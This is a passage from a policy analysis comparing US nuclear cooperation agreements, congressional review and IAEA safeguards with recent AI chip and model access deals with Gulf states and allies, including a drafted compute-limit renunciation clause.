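The two governments signed a first version of the Emirati agreement in January 2009 and then reopened it, mainly to add the explicit ban. The UAE had already announced in 2008 that it would rely on foreign fuel, so Article 7 turned an existing policy into a legal duty and did not require the country to give up a programme. If the UAE breaks that duty, the United States may stop cooperating, demand the return of what it supplied, and end the agreement with 90 days' notice. The duty continues after the agreement ends, for as long as items under the agreement's controls remain in the country.

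In return, the United States agreed to work for a reliable fuel supply. It also confirmed that the UAE's terms would be no less favourable than those of any other Middle Eastern country without nuclear weapons. If one of those countries gets a better deal, the UAE can ask for the details and for talks about amending its own agreement, but it is not automatically released from Article 7.

Critics objected at the time that the restriction did not apply to other potential suppliers, such as France, the Arms Control Association reported. The objection applies most to later buyers, who could choose a seller with less restrictive terms. The UAE could not avoid the restriction by changing suppliers, because a French-built enrichment plant in the UAE would also violate Article 7.

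President Obama told Congress that the agreement could be a model for the region, and in August 2010 a State Department spokesman called it "the gold standard". But according to Kerr and Nikitin, the Obama administration announced in December 2013, after an interagency review, that it would consider each country individually instead of requiring renunciation from all of them.

In the preamble to its 2014 agreement, Vietnam affirmed that it would rely on the international market for fuel and did not intend to acquire enrichment or reprocessing. Obama's message to Congress, in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Agreement for Cooperation* (2014), described this as a "political commitment" and contrasted it with the legally binding provision against enriching or reprocessing American material without consent. Vietnam could therefore enrich uranium from elsewhere without breaching the agreement,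 though doing so would be embarrassing. A State Department official told the Arms Control Association that the political commitment was enough because Vietnam had neither the intention nor the capability to pursue such work. That may have been true in 2014, but the agreement runs for thirty years, and both could change in that time.

South Korea had far more capability and wanted to use it. Davenport writes that Seoul agreed to forgo both technologies in its 1972 agreement. That commitment was probably weaker than the UAE's, since Obama described the Emirati obligation as the first of its kind. When the agreement came up for renewal in 2015, South Korea wanted the option back because it has a growing stock of used fuel to manage, and because it exports reactors and would like to sell fuel with them.

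The 2015 agreement left South Korea's request undecided and set up a high-level joint commission to identify "appropriate options for uranium enrichment". If the commission finds an option that both sides accept, South Korea may enrich uranium up to 20 percent. The commission also considers what to do with used fuel, including whether South Korea may reprocess it. Washington did not agree to any option for ten years.

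That changed on 13 November 2025, when the White House announced in a fact sheet that the United States "supports the process that will lead to" South Korean enrichment and reprocessing for peaceful uses (quoted in International Panel on Fissile Materials, *United States pledges support for enrichment, reprocessing, and naval reactors*, 2025). The support must stay within the existing agreement and US law, so the details are still under negotiation. The timing worried arms control specialists because less than a year earlier the US Energy Department had designated South Korea a "sensitive country", a label for states that pose a proliferation risk, and South Koreans were still debating whether to build nuclear weapons.

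The Saudi agreement, signed in July 2026 and before Congress since August, goes furthest towards enrichment. The two governments will begin a two-year joint study of enrichment as soon as the agreement takes effect. Afterwards, Saudi Arabia may enrich uranium covered by the agreement if both sides agree in writing. A plant using American technology could enrich to 5 percent at first, and to as much as 20 percent after a second study of that level alone. Uranium at 20 percent needs little further work to reach bomb grade.

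Press reports describe the possible enrichment plant as a "black box", which the United States would build and run so that Saudi staff never had direct access to the centrifuges. The Arms Control Association (2026), which opposes the deal, warns that information could still leak during the joint study or through the declarations that Saudi Arabia must make to inspectors, and that a Saudi government could seize the plant after a quarrel with Washington. The United States has never supplied enrichment technology to a country without nuclear weapons, even as a black box.

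The Wall Street Journal has reported that Saudi Arabia could enrich on its own or with another supplier after ten years if the study does not lead to an American-built plant. This further term may be in one of two confidential side letters. If the report is right, Saudi Arabia has accepted a delay rather than the permanent ban the UAE accepted, and the UAE now has grounds to ask for talks about the terms of its own agreement.

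Defenders of such terms usually argue that Saudi Arabia would otherwise turn to Russia or China, which might require less. The Arms Control Association answers that neither country has sold Saudi Arabia enrichment technology so far, and that Russia has little reason to help customers make their own fuel because it earns money supplying fuel for the reactors it builds. But that answer addresses only the sale of enrichment technology, and a buyer can still use rival reactor suppliers to bargain for better American terms.

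Saudi Arabia also made a commercial promise unrelated to weapons. It agreed to work with "Qualified Suppliers" on reactors, fuel and the rest of the fuel cycle, which limits whom it buys from. This category appears intended to favour American companies but can include any firm both governments accept. The promises AI recipients have made are mostly commercial too.

### What AI recipients promise

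In the published AI access deals, no recipient promises to refrain from training frontier models or to keep the supplied models or chips out of military use. The public texts of the British and Australian memoranda have no such terms, and the official descriptions of the Emirati and Saudi partnerships mention none. The full terms of the Gulf partnerships are not public, so the recipients may have made such promises privately.

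Some AI arrangements appear to allow for military use rather than prohibit it. The Commerce Department's rule of July 2026 lets the Emirati armed forces receive advanced chips without a licence, and the department cited the UAE's military support for the United States as one reason. OpenAI's memorandum with Britain lists defence and security among the areas where the government might use its models.

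Washington attaches a peaceful-use condition to some AI chips for buyers in China. Since January 2026 the Commerce Department has been willing to consider licences for certain advanced chips, such as Nvidia's H200. According to Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026), the conditions include non-military use, a 50 percent cap on sales and third-party testing. In nuclear trade, Japan and South Korea make the same peaceful-use promise as any other partner without nuclear weapons, because American policy treats each additional nuclear-armed state as a danger, even a friendly one. American chip policy focuses mainly on China, and it treats an ally's military use of AI as acceptable or even welcome.

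A peaceful-use promise for AI would also be harder to draft. The exception for electricity in Article 9 works because a power station serves everyone on the grid and isn't built specifically for an air base. A general-purpose AI model is similar when a defence ministry uses it to draft letters about pensions, but the same model on the same servers could also help to choose targets. Negotiators would have to separate uses of a single service, whereas the nuclear drafters mostly had to separate physical things.

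Recipients do make promises about China, money and security. Fudan University reports that the UAE accepted American security conditions, including removing Huawei equipment, and committed about $1.4 trillion to American energy and AI projects over a decade. G42's earlier agreement with Microsoft followed the same pattern on a smaller scale.

In *How to Gauge Whether Trump's AI Chip Deals With Gulf Countries*, written at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace the day after Trump unveiled the Abu Dhabi campus, Alasdair Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025) suggested commitments that Washington should obtain. Companies that receive many chips should cut financial and ownership ties to China and Russia and remove those countries' technology. Large data centres should meet the cybersecurity standards that federal contractors follow, and should not let Chinese customers train advanced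 models in them remotely. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy also wanted limits on Gulf investment in China's AI and chip industries, since American investors already face such limits.

These conditions are sensible for keeping technology out of Chinese hands, and they have counterparts in the nuclear rules on physical security and retransfer. But they do not limit what the recipient itself may do. A Gulf company that removed all its Huawei equipment and guarded its servers perfectly could still train the most capable model its chips allowed.

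The investment pledges restrain the recipient even less. They might make a government more cautious, because American sanctions could reach its assets in the United States. But Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy warn that the headline figures often include projects already under way and tend to turn out smaller when examined.

A limit on chips can partly replace a promise not to train a frontier model, because a company without enough chips cannot train one. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy judged in May 2025 that tens of thousands of chips over two or three years would be a manageable risk. More than about 400,000 Nvidia H100 equivalents would put a Gulf company on course for a frontier-scale data centre.

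The 35,000 GB300s approved for G42 that November were well below that. By the paper's estimate, the GB300's predecessor, the GB200, is equivalent to about two and a half H100s, and at the same rate G42's allowance comes to roughly 87,500 H100s. But the supplier sets this kind of ceiling and can lift it. The July 2026 rule removed the ceiling for G42, at least until the company's approval expires in April 2027, and did not replace it with a promise about training.

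### The tiered chip rules of early 2026

For a few weeks in early 2026, the Commerce Department considered turning these one-off deals into a general rule. The draft would have required American approval for AI chip exports to anywhere in the world, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026). It sorted purchases by size instead of sorting countries into three groups, as Biden's diffusion rule had.

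Fudan University, working from press reports, describes three tiers based on the number of chips. Buyers of fewer than 1,000 GB300s would have had a lighter procedure. Larger buyers would have needed US government approval before applying for a licence, and would probably have had to disclose their customers and business plans. If one company held more than 200,000 chips, the host government would have had to give security assurances and the recipient would have had to make "matching investment" in American AI. At about two kilowatts per chip, the lower threshold corresponds to a 2-megawatt computer room and the upper one to a 400-megawatt campus.

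Karen Freifeld (2026) of Reuters, citing a document the agency had seen, gives a somewhat different account. Foreign firms wanting up to 100,000 chips would have needed assurances between governments. For 200,000 or more, the department was considering requiring either investment in American data centres or security guarantees, whereas Fudan's account has both conditions applying at the top tier. The accounts may differ because the draft had not been settled.

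The department had circulated it to other agencies in late February and withdrew it on 13 March. A US official said it was only ever a draft. A White House official had already told Axios that it did not reflect what Trump had said on export controls. A former official told Freifeld that the withdrawal probably came from disagreement inside the administration.

Some supporters of strict controls also criticised the rule. Saif Khan, a former Biden official, agreed that it could help prevent the spread of the technology. But he thought its worldwide licence requirement was too broad and raised the concern that the administration wanted leverage over allies more than security. Three days after the withdrawal, the Commerce Department invited American companies to propose export packages under the American AI Exports Program.

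The draft came closer to the nuclear pattern than anything in force now, because large buyers would have needed a commitment from their government in addition to signing themselves. The published accounts contain no sign that any tier would have limited what the buyer could train, though the "security guarantees," which the reports do not spell out, might have included such a limit.

### Drafting a renunciation clause for AI

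An AI counterpart to Article 7 would presumably cover the training of frontier models. A country that can enrich uranium no longer needs its supplier's fuel, and a country that can train a frontier model no longer needs its supplier's models. Modelled on the Emirati text, with a limit on computing, the clause might read:

> The Recipient shall not, within its territory, train any AI model using more than 10^26 computing operations, or possess facilities designed or used primarily for such training.

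An operation here is a single addition or multiplication. 10^26, a 1 followed by 26 zeros, is the level above which President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers to report to the government. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second at best, and perhaps 40 percent of that over a long training run. One chip would therefore take about 2.9 million days to reach the limit, and G42's November 2025 allowance of chips would take about 33 days. The clause would prohibit a training run of this size, which at least one recipient's approved purchases would have made possible.

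A recipient could easily get around the limit of 10^26 operations by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on new data. Suppose it downloads a powerful model whose developer has published the weights, then uses 10^23 operations to adapt the model to military planning. The recipient would have a capable model of its own after using a thousandth of the limit, and 100 H100s could do the work in a month.

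The drafters could also count the original developer's computing. Then a hospital that adjusted the same model to read X-rays would put its country in breach. A compromise might count the developer's computing only when the recipient adds a substantial share of its own, but the promise would again not cover adaptations that need little computing.

Nuclear negotiators had an easier version of this problem because plutonium can be divided by weight. When American fuel produces plutonium in a reactor with no American equipment, American rights apply to a share of the plutonium based on how much of the fuel was American. A model's abilities cannot be divided this way between the first developer's work and the second's.

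Training abroad is a bigger gap. The clause, like Article 7, applies only "within its territory", so an Emirati company could rent chips in another country, train a model there, and bring home the weights, and with them all the capability the clause was meant to prevent. The same limit matters little in the nuclear agreement, because when the UAE buys enrichment abroad, it receives low-enriched fuel and no ability to enrich, and plutonium recovered from its used fuel in France or Britain can return only with American agreement.

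Borrowing from Article 10, which covers activities under the UAE's control "anywhere", would fix the wording. Enforcing the broader promise would be harder, since the supplier would have to know who was renting computers around the world and for what. The United States has started to collect some of that information about Chinese firms. Since 19 November 2026 it has required a licence for advanced chips used in data centres that provide "significant" computing to companies with headquarters or a parent in China or another country under an American arms embargo, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. The rule could conceivably be extended to companies from partner countries. But it applies only to American technology, so it would not reach a data centre built entirely with Chinese chips.

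The limit would also weaken over time, because researchers keep finding ways to train a model of a given ability with less computing. If the computing needed halved every year, a model that took 10^26 operations when the clause was signed would take about 1.25 × 10^25 three years later, an eighth of the limit. The recipient could then train it without breaking the clause.

A limit on computing restricts an input to the model, but the danger depends on what the resulting model can do. A ban on uranium enrichment doesn't have this problem. A better centrifuge uses less electricity, but a uranium bomb still needs highly enriched uranium, and Article 7 prohibits the enrichment plant however efficient it is.

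The parties could agree to lower the limit over time, though each reduction would restrict more ordinary work. They could instead define the limit by what a model can do, but they would need a test that both governments trust, and they could run it only after the model existed. If they copied the Emirati agreement's review article, either side could request a review in light of new technology, but any amendment would need both sides' consent, so a recipient that benefited from the outdated limit could refuse.

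The part of the clause about facilities is hard to apply because a data centre can train a model one month and answer customers' questions the next, using the same chips. "Designed or used primarily" for training may therefore describe it only some of the time. A centrifuge plant, by contrast, is built to enrich uranium, and inspectors can recognise one. The clause could also prohibit a campus in Abu Dhabi where American companies train their own models, though neither government wants to stop this. An American-run data centre on Emirati soil is closer to the black box that Saudi Arabia may get than to anything the UAE renounced, and the host government could seize either one.

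A supplier might still obtain some version of this promise. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy note that AI chips need replacing after three to five years, and they thought in 2025 that American leverage was probably greater than it would be for years to come. But when the UAE gave up enrichment in 2009, it had already decided to buy its fuel abroad. The Gulf governments have made no such decision about AI, and the Saudi partnership with the United States lists building national capabilities among its purposes.

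## Congressional review

A signed 123 agreement cannot take effect until Congress has had 90 days of session to review it and, if enough members object, block it. Neither the Gulf chip partnerships nor the company memoranda went through this kind of review.

### The procedure

Since 2008, the law has required the president to keep the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the Senate Foreign Relations Committee "fully and currently informed" of negotiations on a new or amended agreement, according to Kerr and Nikitin. Members can therefore press for changes before negotiators settle the text.

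Once a text exists, the State Department writes a Nuclear Proliferation Assessment Statement, which explains how the agreement meets the nine criteria. The statement is unclassified, but the department also prepares a classified annex in consultation with the Director of National Intelligence. The president must then make the written determination on defence and security, a requirement that dates from the 1954 Act.

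The review has two periods. The president first submits the text and the unclassified statement to the two committees and consults them for at least 30 days. He then submits the agreement, the annex and his determination to the full Congress. This starts a second period of 60 days. In practice, presidents send the whole package on the first day, and the second period begins as soon as the first ends.

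At the start of the 60 days, each chamber automatically receives a joint resolution on the agreement. The committees are supposed to hold hearings and recommend a vote for or against. If a committee has not reported the resolution after 45 days, the chamber can take it up without the committee under expedited rules, so a chairman who favours the agreement cannot prevent a vote by doing nothing.

All of these periods are measured in days of "continuous session". Every calendar day counts, including weekends, except when either chamber has adjourned for more than three days under a resolution that both have passed. The count returns to zero when a Congress ends its final session, so an agreement submitted in the autumn of an election year may have to start again in the next Congress.

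### What it takes to stop an agreement

An ordinary agreement, one that meets all nine criteria, may take effect after the 60 days unless a resolution of disapproval has become law. Such a resolution goes to the president, who has just approved the agreement and would presumably veto it. Congress can override a veto only with a two-thirds vote in each chamber, so if every member votes, 34 senators or 146 representatives are enough to sustain it.

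An ordinary agreement takes effect if Congress does nothing, but an agreement that the president has exempted from one of the criteria takes effect only if a resolution of approval becomes law within the 60 days. A majority against an exempted agreement in either chamber can therefore stop it.

Presidents therefore have a strong reason to meet the nine criteria. The Saudi agreement meets them, so it counts as ordinary. Its critics most dislike that it requires neither the Additional Protocol nor a ban on enrichment, but these omissions do not make it any harder to bring into force.

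Congress originally had more power to block an agreement. Under the 1978 Act, the two chambers could do so by concurrent resolution, which the president cannot veto. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* that Congress could not overturn executive decisions in this way, and in 1985 Congress changed the procedure so that the president can veto a resolution blocking an agreement. The Act still allows concurrent resolutions on disputed export licences, a provision that Kerr and Nikitin consider arguably unconstitutional.

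### What review has done in practice

Congress has never stopped a 123 agreement by enacting a disapproval. It has had more effect through separate laws about particular agreements.

The first US–China agreement is the clearest case. A 1985 law barred export licences until the president had certified that China would use American items solely for peaceful purposes and reported on China's non-proliferation policies, and another 30 days of congressional session had passed. The law that suspended cooperation after the Tiananmen crackdown added a further certification.

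President Clinton signed the certifications on 12 January 1998 and the review ended on 18 March, so the 30-day wait lasted 65 calendar days. By attaching conditions to the licences in 1985, Congress had preserved the agreement and kept some control over the trade for twelve years. Simple disapproval would have ended the agreement and left China free to buy elsewhere without American terms.

India needed special treatment because it does not accept safeguards on all its nuclear facilities. The Hyde Act of December 2006 allowed the president to waive several requirements of the Atomic Energy Act for an Indian agreement if he determined that certain conditions had been met. President George W. Bush submitted that determination on 10 September 2008 and signed a law approving the agreement 28 days later, on 8 October, which shows that the 90-day timetable need not delay an agreement that both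 the White House and Congress want.

The 2008 law also set up a separate review for any later arrangement that let India reprocess American-supplied fuel. The two governments signed one in July 2010, and Congress did not object during the 30 days of session it had for review. The Bush administration had argued that the cooperation agreement would lead to sales of American reactors, but the Arms Control Association points out that no American company has sold India one since.

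Agreements with close allies can also run short of review time. President Obama submitted a renewed agreement with Norway on 14 June 2016, but too few days of session remained before that Congress ended. Congress had to pass a law to approve it, which took until 16 December. In 2010 the House passed a similar bill for Australia as a precaution, although there turned out to be enough days of session.

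Delay can also allow events to stop an agreement before it takes effect. Bush sent Congress an agreement with Russia in May 2008 and withdrew it that September, after Russia's war with Georgia. Obama resubmitted it in 2010, and it entered into force in January 2011. If the agreement had taken effect when it was signed, Bush would have had to suspend it while it was in force.

### The Saudi agreement in Congress

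The first step in the Saudi case, a report to four congressional committees, came eight months before the signing. The 2020 defence authorisation act bars the president from sending Congress a proliferation assessment for a new partner that has no Additional Protocol in operation, and an agreement cannot go forward without that assessment. The bar lifts 90 days after the president sends the committees a report on how the agreement would serve American security without contributing to proliferation, so the act does not strictly require the partner to adopt the protocol.

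The Trump administration sent that report in November 2025, so the bar had lifted by the end of February 2026 without a vote. In effect, the rule requires a president to explain why a partner will not adopt the protocol.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| November 2025 | Report to Congress that lifts the Additional Protocol bar |
| 16 July 2026 | President Trump signs the determination |
| 20 and 22 July | The American and Saudi energy ministers sign the agreement |
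| 24 August | Date of the letter sending the agreement to Congress |
| 27 August | Entry in the Congressional Record as House Document 119-191 |
| About 15 September | Probable start of the 30-day consultation |
| 15 October | Senators introduce a disapproval resolution; probable start of the 60 days |
| 29 November | Date after which the Senate can vote on the resolution |
| 13 December | Probable end of the 60 days |

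The agreement probably reached Congress on 24 August. The letter to the Speaker of the House has that date, and FBC News' *Trump sends Saudi nuclear deal to Congress* (2026) reports that an American official told Reuters the agreement went to Congress that Monday. *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026), from the Arab Gulf States Institute, a research centre in Washington, gives 24 July, which is probably the wrong month. The Congressional Record (2026) for 27 August, when the House sat for three minutes during its August recess, lists the agreement as House Document 119-191 and refers it to the Foreign Affairs Committee.

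The 90 days seem to have started even later. Parks (2026) wrote in *Trump pushes Saudi Arabia nuclear deal through to Congress* that the committees would have 90 days once they returned from recess. Senators Jeff Merkley and Edward Markey, both Democrats, introduced their resolution on 15 October and expected it to be open to a vote after 29 November, according to Merkley's press release, *Merkley, Markey Announce Joint Resolution of Disapproval on U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026). The vote was expected before 13 December, according to a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *Vote on Trump's Saudi nuclear deal expected before December 13*.

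These dates are all consistent with 15 October being the first of the 60 days. On that count, the committees lost control of the resolution after 28 November, the period ends on 13 December, and the 30 days of consultation began on 15 September.

Democrats won majorities in both chambers on 3 November and take control in January. If the 90-day count had begun a few weeks later, the old Congress would have ended before the count finished, and it would have restarted under Democratic majorities.

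The administration shared the two confidential side letters with Congress, but the public cannot read them. Even members may not have the whole agreement. Brad Sherman, a senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, read the classified part and said it included a blank page labelled "to be filled in later" (*Congressman Brad Sherman Statement on Trump Administration Deal*, 2026). Sherman opposes the agreement, and no one outside Congress can check this account. If it is accurate, the blank page is a serious defect, because Congress is legally supposed to review a complete agreement.

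President Trump has also insisted that cooperation depends on Saudi Arabia joining the Abraham Accords, the 2020 agreements under which several Arab states recognised Israel. The text before Congress does not include that condition, so Congress cannot hold either government to it.

Congress has not used all its powers. The Arms Control Association complained on 30 November that neither chamber had held public hearings. House Democrats had introduced their own disapproval resolution in September (Zengerle, 2026, *US Democrats look to stop Trump's Saudi nuclear deal*).

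On 1 December Merkley and Markey told reporters that they expected the Senate to vote late that week or early the next. The resolution was unlikely to win majorities in both chambers, according to *US senators expect vote soon on bid to block Saudi nuclear pact* (2026), a Reuters report in The Express Tribune. On 3 December AGSI expected the agreement to come into force later that month.

Merkley and Markey promised to keep trying after January to stop the agreement or add restrictions. The new Congress could copy the 1985 law and put conditions on exports to Saudi Arabia, but Trump could veto that as well. Markey has also proposed a bill that would reverse the default by keeping any Saudi agreement from taking effect until Congress approved it by law. PolicyRisk's *No Nuclear Weapons for Saudi Arabia Act of 2026* summarises the bill.

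### What Congress sees of AI access deals

No US law requires congressional review before an AI access deal takes effect. The British and Australian memoranda are between a company and a foreign government, so the US administration has nothing to submit. The US government is a party to the Gulf partnerships, but the administration concluded them without seeking congressional approval.

The Commerce Department licenses the chips themselves under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The Act requires the department to keep licence applications confidential, though the chairman or senior minority member of a responsible committee can request them. A law passed in 2025 requires annual reports to Congress on licence applications for blacklisted companies in China and other countries under an American arms embargo. This requirement does not cover G42 or Humain. Members of Congress could learn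 from a public press release that each company was allowed to buy the equivalent of 35,000 GB300s.

The July 2026 rule that exempted listed users in the UAE from licensing is a partial exception, because it is a regulation. Under the Congressional Review Act of 1996, Congress can overturn a recent regulation by joint resolution, though the president can veto the resolution. In principle, Congress could have cancelled the UAE exemption this way. It could not have used this procedure against the November 2025 licences, because a licence for one buyer is not a regulation.

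The government can bypass Congress just as easily when it cuts off access. The June 2026 directive that interrupted access to Anthropic's models was a letter issued without review.

The Case-Zablocki Act is probably the closest thing to a reporting requirement for the Gulf partnerships. Since 1972 it has required the executive branch to send Congress the international agreements it concludes without a vote. Until 2023 it covered only binding agreements, so an administration could avoid it by calling a document a memorandum of understanding.

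The amended Act also covers some non-binding documents. Each month the State Department must send congressional leaders and the two foreign affairs committees the text of any "qualifying non-binding instrument" from the previous month. A document qualifies if it could reasonably be expected to have a significant effect on American foreign policy, or if the chairman or senior minority member of either committee asks about it in writing. The department must also publish most of these texts within 120 days.

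A framework that opened the Gulf to hundreds of thousands of AI chips would seem to meet the first test. Even if the department disagreed, a single senior member of the minority party could bring the document under the Act with a letter. But the Act only gives members the text after officials have signed it, with no vote or waiting period. It does not cover company memoranda, because the US government takes no part in them.

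### Bills modelled on arms sales

Members of Congress who want a say over chip exports have mostly looked to the rules for arms sales. Under the Arms Export Control Act of 1976, the president must notify Congress of large sales, usually 30 days in advance, or 15 days for NATO members and a few other allies. Any senator can introduce a disapproval resolution and force a vote even if the committee does not act on it (Navy Times 2019).

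The president can also veto a resolution of disapproval under this procedure. In 2019 the Trump administration declared an emergency to skip the waiting period for 22 arms sales, mostly to Saudi Arabia and the UAE. The Senate passed resolutions against all 22. The House passed three of them, Trump vetoed those three, and the Senate failed to override the vetoes. The sales went ahead, but each senator had to take a public position on them.

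The Senate voted on an arms sale to the UAE in 2025 but never held a corresponding vote on the AI chips. On 15 May, the day the Abu Dhabi campus was unveiled, senators introduced a resolution to block the arms sale. On 11 June the Senate voted 56 to 39 against taking it up, according to the bill tracker FastDemocracy.

The AI OVERWATCH Act would apply the arms-sales procedure to some chip licences. Congress would have 30 days to review a licence to export advanced AI chips to China or another adversary and could block it by joint resolution. Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the bill in December 2025, after Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China. The committee approved it by a large majority in January 2026, although the White House's AI adviser, David Sacks, opposed it. The bill still had to pass the full House and the Senate.

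Even if it became law, the Act would not change the Gulf deals, because it covers only adversaries. The nuclear procedure covers friendly states too, so Norway's agreement had to go through it just as China's did. Unless Congress passed a wider bill, the executive branch alone would still decide on chip exports to friendly countries.

The annual defence bill is the most likely way to pass a chip measure, because Congress passes one every year and members attach other proposals to it. In December 2025, however, negotiators dropped the GAIN AI Act, a Senate provision that would have made chipmakers serve American customers before selling advanced chips to China. A year later Congress was again weighing stricter chip controls for the defence bill, The Washington Sun reported in *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (2026). According to the headline,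 members were seeking the president's agreement first, which they need in practice because he can veto the bill.

### Whether review would suit AI deals

The strongest evidence for review comes from the documents it forces the executive branch to write. In the unclassified Saudi assessment, American officials acknowledged the crown prince's "concerning public statements" about matching an Iranian bomb and noted that Saudi Arabia "currently lacks comprehensive export control and dual-use regulations". Dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, include advanced AI chips. Weak rules on re-exporting such goods are an obvious concern when the United States sends a country tens of thousands of chips that China wants. Officials published that finding because nuclear law required an assessment, but no law required one before the Commerce Department approved Humain's chips eight months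 earlier.

Supporters of review can also argue that it makes a deal last. The Biden administration's AI diffusion rule never took effect, and the Commerce Department could withdraw the UAE's exemption on its own. By contrast, the 123 agreement that Indonesia signed in 1980 is still in force after eight presidents. Review is probably not the main reason, since these agreements are also binding and have fixed terms. An agreement can also stay in force without protecting the trade it covers. The 2018 restrictions on nuclear exports to China stopped much of the trade but left the agreement intact. Review offers less security when a deal passes on party lines, because the opposing party may try to rewrite the terms when it wins an election, a prospect Saudi Arabia now faces.

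The main argument against copying the procedure is that it does little to constrain a determined president. In November 2025 the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat on the Senate Foreign Relations Committee both said that a Saudi agreement should meet the gold standard. The administration submitted one that did not, and the committee held no public hearing on it. Members who want to change an agreement's terms have had more success setting conditions in a separate law than using the 90-day review, but such a law needs either the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

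Speed is the other difficulty. Recent agreements with Singapore, Thailand and the Philippines met no serious opposition but still took 134, 176 and 229 days from signature to entry into force. The partners' own procedures may account for some of that time. The exemption that lets G42 buy chips without a licence lasts 270 days, from July 2026 to April 2027, so a review as long as Singapore's would have used up about half of it. A restricted model that a developer offers abroad to help defenders fix software flaws may lose most of its value during such a review, as attackers get similar tools.

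This objection is weaker than it seems, because Congress reviews a Section 123 agreement once, not each nuclear shipment under it. Regulators can then license exports under the agreement for thirty years. The AI OVERWATCH Act instead copies the arms-sales procedure, in which Congress reviews each large transaction. Members would review one batch of chips after another under the same terms, and each review would delay a product that loses value quickly.

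An AI procedure closer to Section 123 would have Congress review the framework with a recipient government, such as the partnership with the UAE, and leave the licences to the Commerce Department. A delay of several months matters less for a framework meant to last for years. But Congress would need a binding text with specific terms to review, and the Gulf partnerships have so far produced no such public document.

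## Safeguards and inspection

Once a 123 agreement is in force, outside inspectors take over from Congress and apply safeguards. The recipient keeps accounts of its nuclear material, and the inspectors compare these with what they can measure, seal or film on the site. They aim to catch a government moving material from its power programme into a bomb, early enough for other governments to react.

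Safeguards and physical security both involve cameras and locked rooms, but the host government runs physical security, using guards, fences and alarms to keep thieves out, while safeguards are meant to detect theft by that government itself. Intelligence agencies look for undeclared plants without asking the host's permission. Safeguards inspectors enter by agreement, and for decades they went only to places the host had listed.

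### From American inspectors to the IAEA

At first the supplier did its own inspections. The 1955 agreement with Israel let American representatives inspect the leased fuel. By the end of 1959 the United States had cooperation agreements with 42 countries, according to David Fischer (2007), a South African diplomat who helped draft the IAEA's statute. The IAEA opened in 1957 with no safeguards system. Fischer recalls that for several years suppliers shipped material under American inspection, Euratom inspection, or none.

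Recipient governments that could tolerate "friendly American inspectors" in exchange for nuclear technology objected to unknown foreigners, possibly from hostile countries, walking around their most advanced laboratories, according to Fischer in the IAEA Bulletin (1997). The Soviet Union compared the IAEA's plans to a spider's web for trapping developing countries, and India also opposed them. The first IAEA system, approved in 1961, covered only research reactors with up to 100 megawatts of thermal power. Inspectors had to give a week's notice, and the host government chose their airport and route.

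The Soviet Union dropped its opposition to IAEA safeguards in 1963, and by 1968 the agency had rules for almost every type of nuclear plant. The United States could now hand over its own inspections to the IAEA. According to a congressional hearing record from the mid-1960s, the United States and six partners had amended their agreements in a single year to do this, and an amendment then before a subcommittee would start the same process with Israel. Under both U.S. and IAEA inspection, the recipient accepted inspection of the supplied items only.

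From 1970, the Non-Proliferation Treaty required member countries without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear work. The IAEA's board approved a system for this in 1971. West Germany and Japan, whose industries had the most to protect, feared that inspectors would take trade secrets. The system's drafters therefore confined routine inspections to agreed "strategic points" inside plants that each government had declared.

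The 1971 system relies on bookkeeping. For each plant and each period, inspectors calculate:

> material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

The difference between the recorded and measured amounts of nuclear material should be zero, but no measurement is perfect. If a reprocessing plant separates 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1 percent, measurement error alone could produce a gap of 80 kilograms. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms as roughly enough for a first bomb. Seals and cameras reduce the uncertainty, but specialists spent much of the late 1970s and 1980s arguing about whether the IAEA could safeguard a large plant of this kind. Fischer called the preoccupation "mufomania", after the initials of "material unaccounted for".

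The argument was about the wrong danger, because a government that wanted a bomb did not need to skim plutonium from an inspected plant if it could build another in secret. In 1991 it emerged that Iraq, a party to the treaty since 1969, had built an extensive weapons programme that inspectors had not detected. According to Fischer, IAEA officials had speculated about hidden plants in the 1960s, but they expected intelligence agencies to find them and the IAEA to follow up with special inspections, which it hardly ever used.

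### The Additional Protocol and the Saudi substitute

The IAEA adopted the Additional Protocol in 1997 in response to Iraq's secret nuclear program. A government that accepts it must tell the IAEA about its uranium mines and about nuclear work that involves no nuclear material, such as centrifuge manufacture. Inspectors may visit these places and may ask to see undeclared ones when they find inconsistencies. They still depend on tips to find undeclared sites. A Soviet satellite spotted South Africa's preparations for a nuclear test in 1977, and American satellites found undeclared plants in North Korea. The Protocol gives inspectors the right to follow up such leads on the ground.

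The Protocol is voluntary, but 55 of the 65 countries with nuclear facilities and no nuclear weapons have accepted it, according to safeguards specialist John Carlson in The Korea Times' *Nuclear Safeguards Must Be Strengthened, Not Compromised*. Iran, Egypt, Syria and Saudi Arabia are among those that have not. Saudi officials have objected that it could give non-Muslims access to the holy sites. Saudi Arabia was also slow to accept ordinary safeguards, and until 2024 it remained under a reduced regime meant for countries with almost no nuclear material.

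Saudi Arabia signed a bilateral safeguards agreement instead of the Protocol, alongside the 123 agreement of July 2026 (Department of Energy, *United States and Saudi Arabia Reach Historic Nuclear Cooperation Agreement*, 2026). IAEA inspectors would carry out the safeguards agreement, and the IAEA's board must approve it before any nuclear cooperation begins. Much of it comes from the Protocol, including the notice that inspectors must give.

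| | Additional Protocol | Saudi bilateral agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Where it applies | The whole country | "Covered sites", where American–Saudi cooperation takes place |
| Notice before a visit | 24 hours, or 2 hours if inspectors are already on the site | The same |
| Centrifuge research without nuclear material | Government reports it; inspectors may visit | No access to Saudi Arabia's own research sites |
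| Uranium mines and mills | Government reports them; inspectors may visit | Outside the agreement if Saudi Arabia runs them alone |
| Environmental samples | At particular places and, if the board approves the method, over wide areas | At particular places on covered sites |
| If a question remains | Inspectors may ask to visit other places, including undeclared ones | The two governments consult the IAEA |

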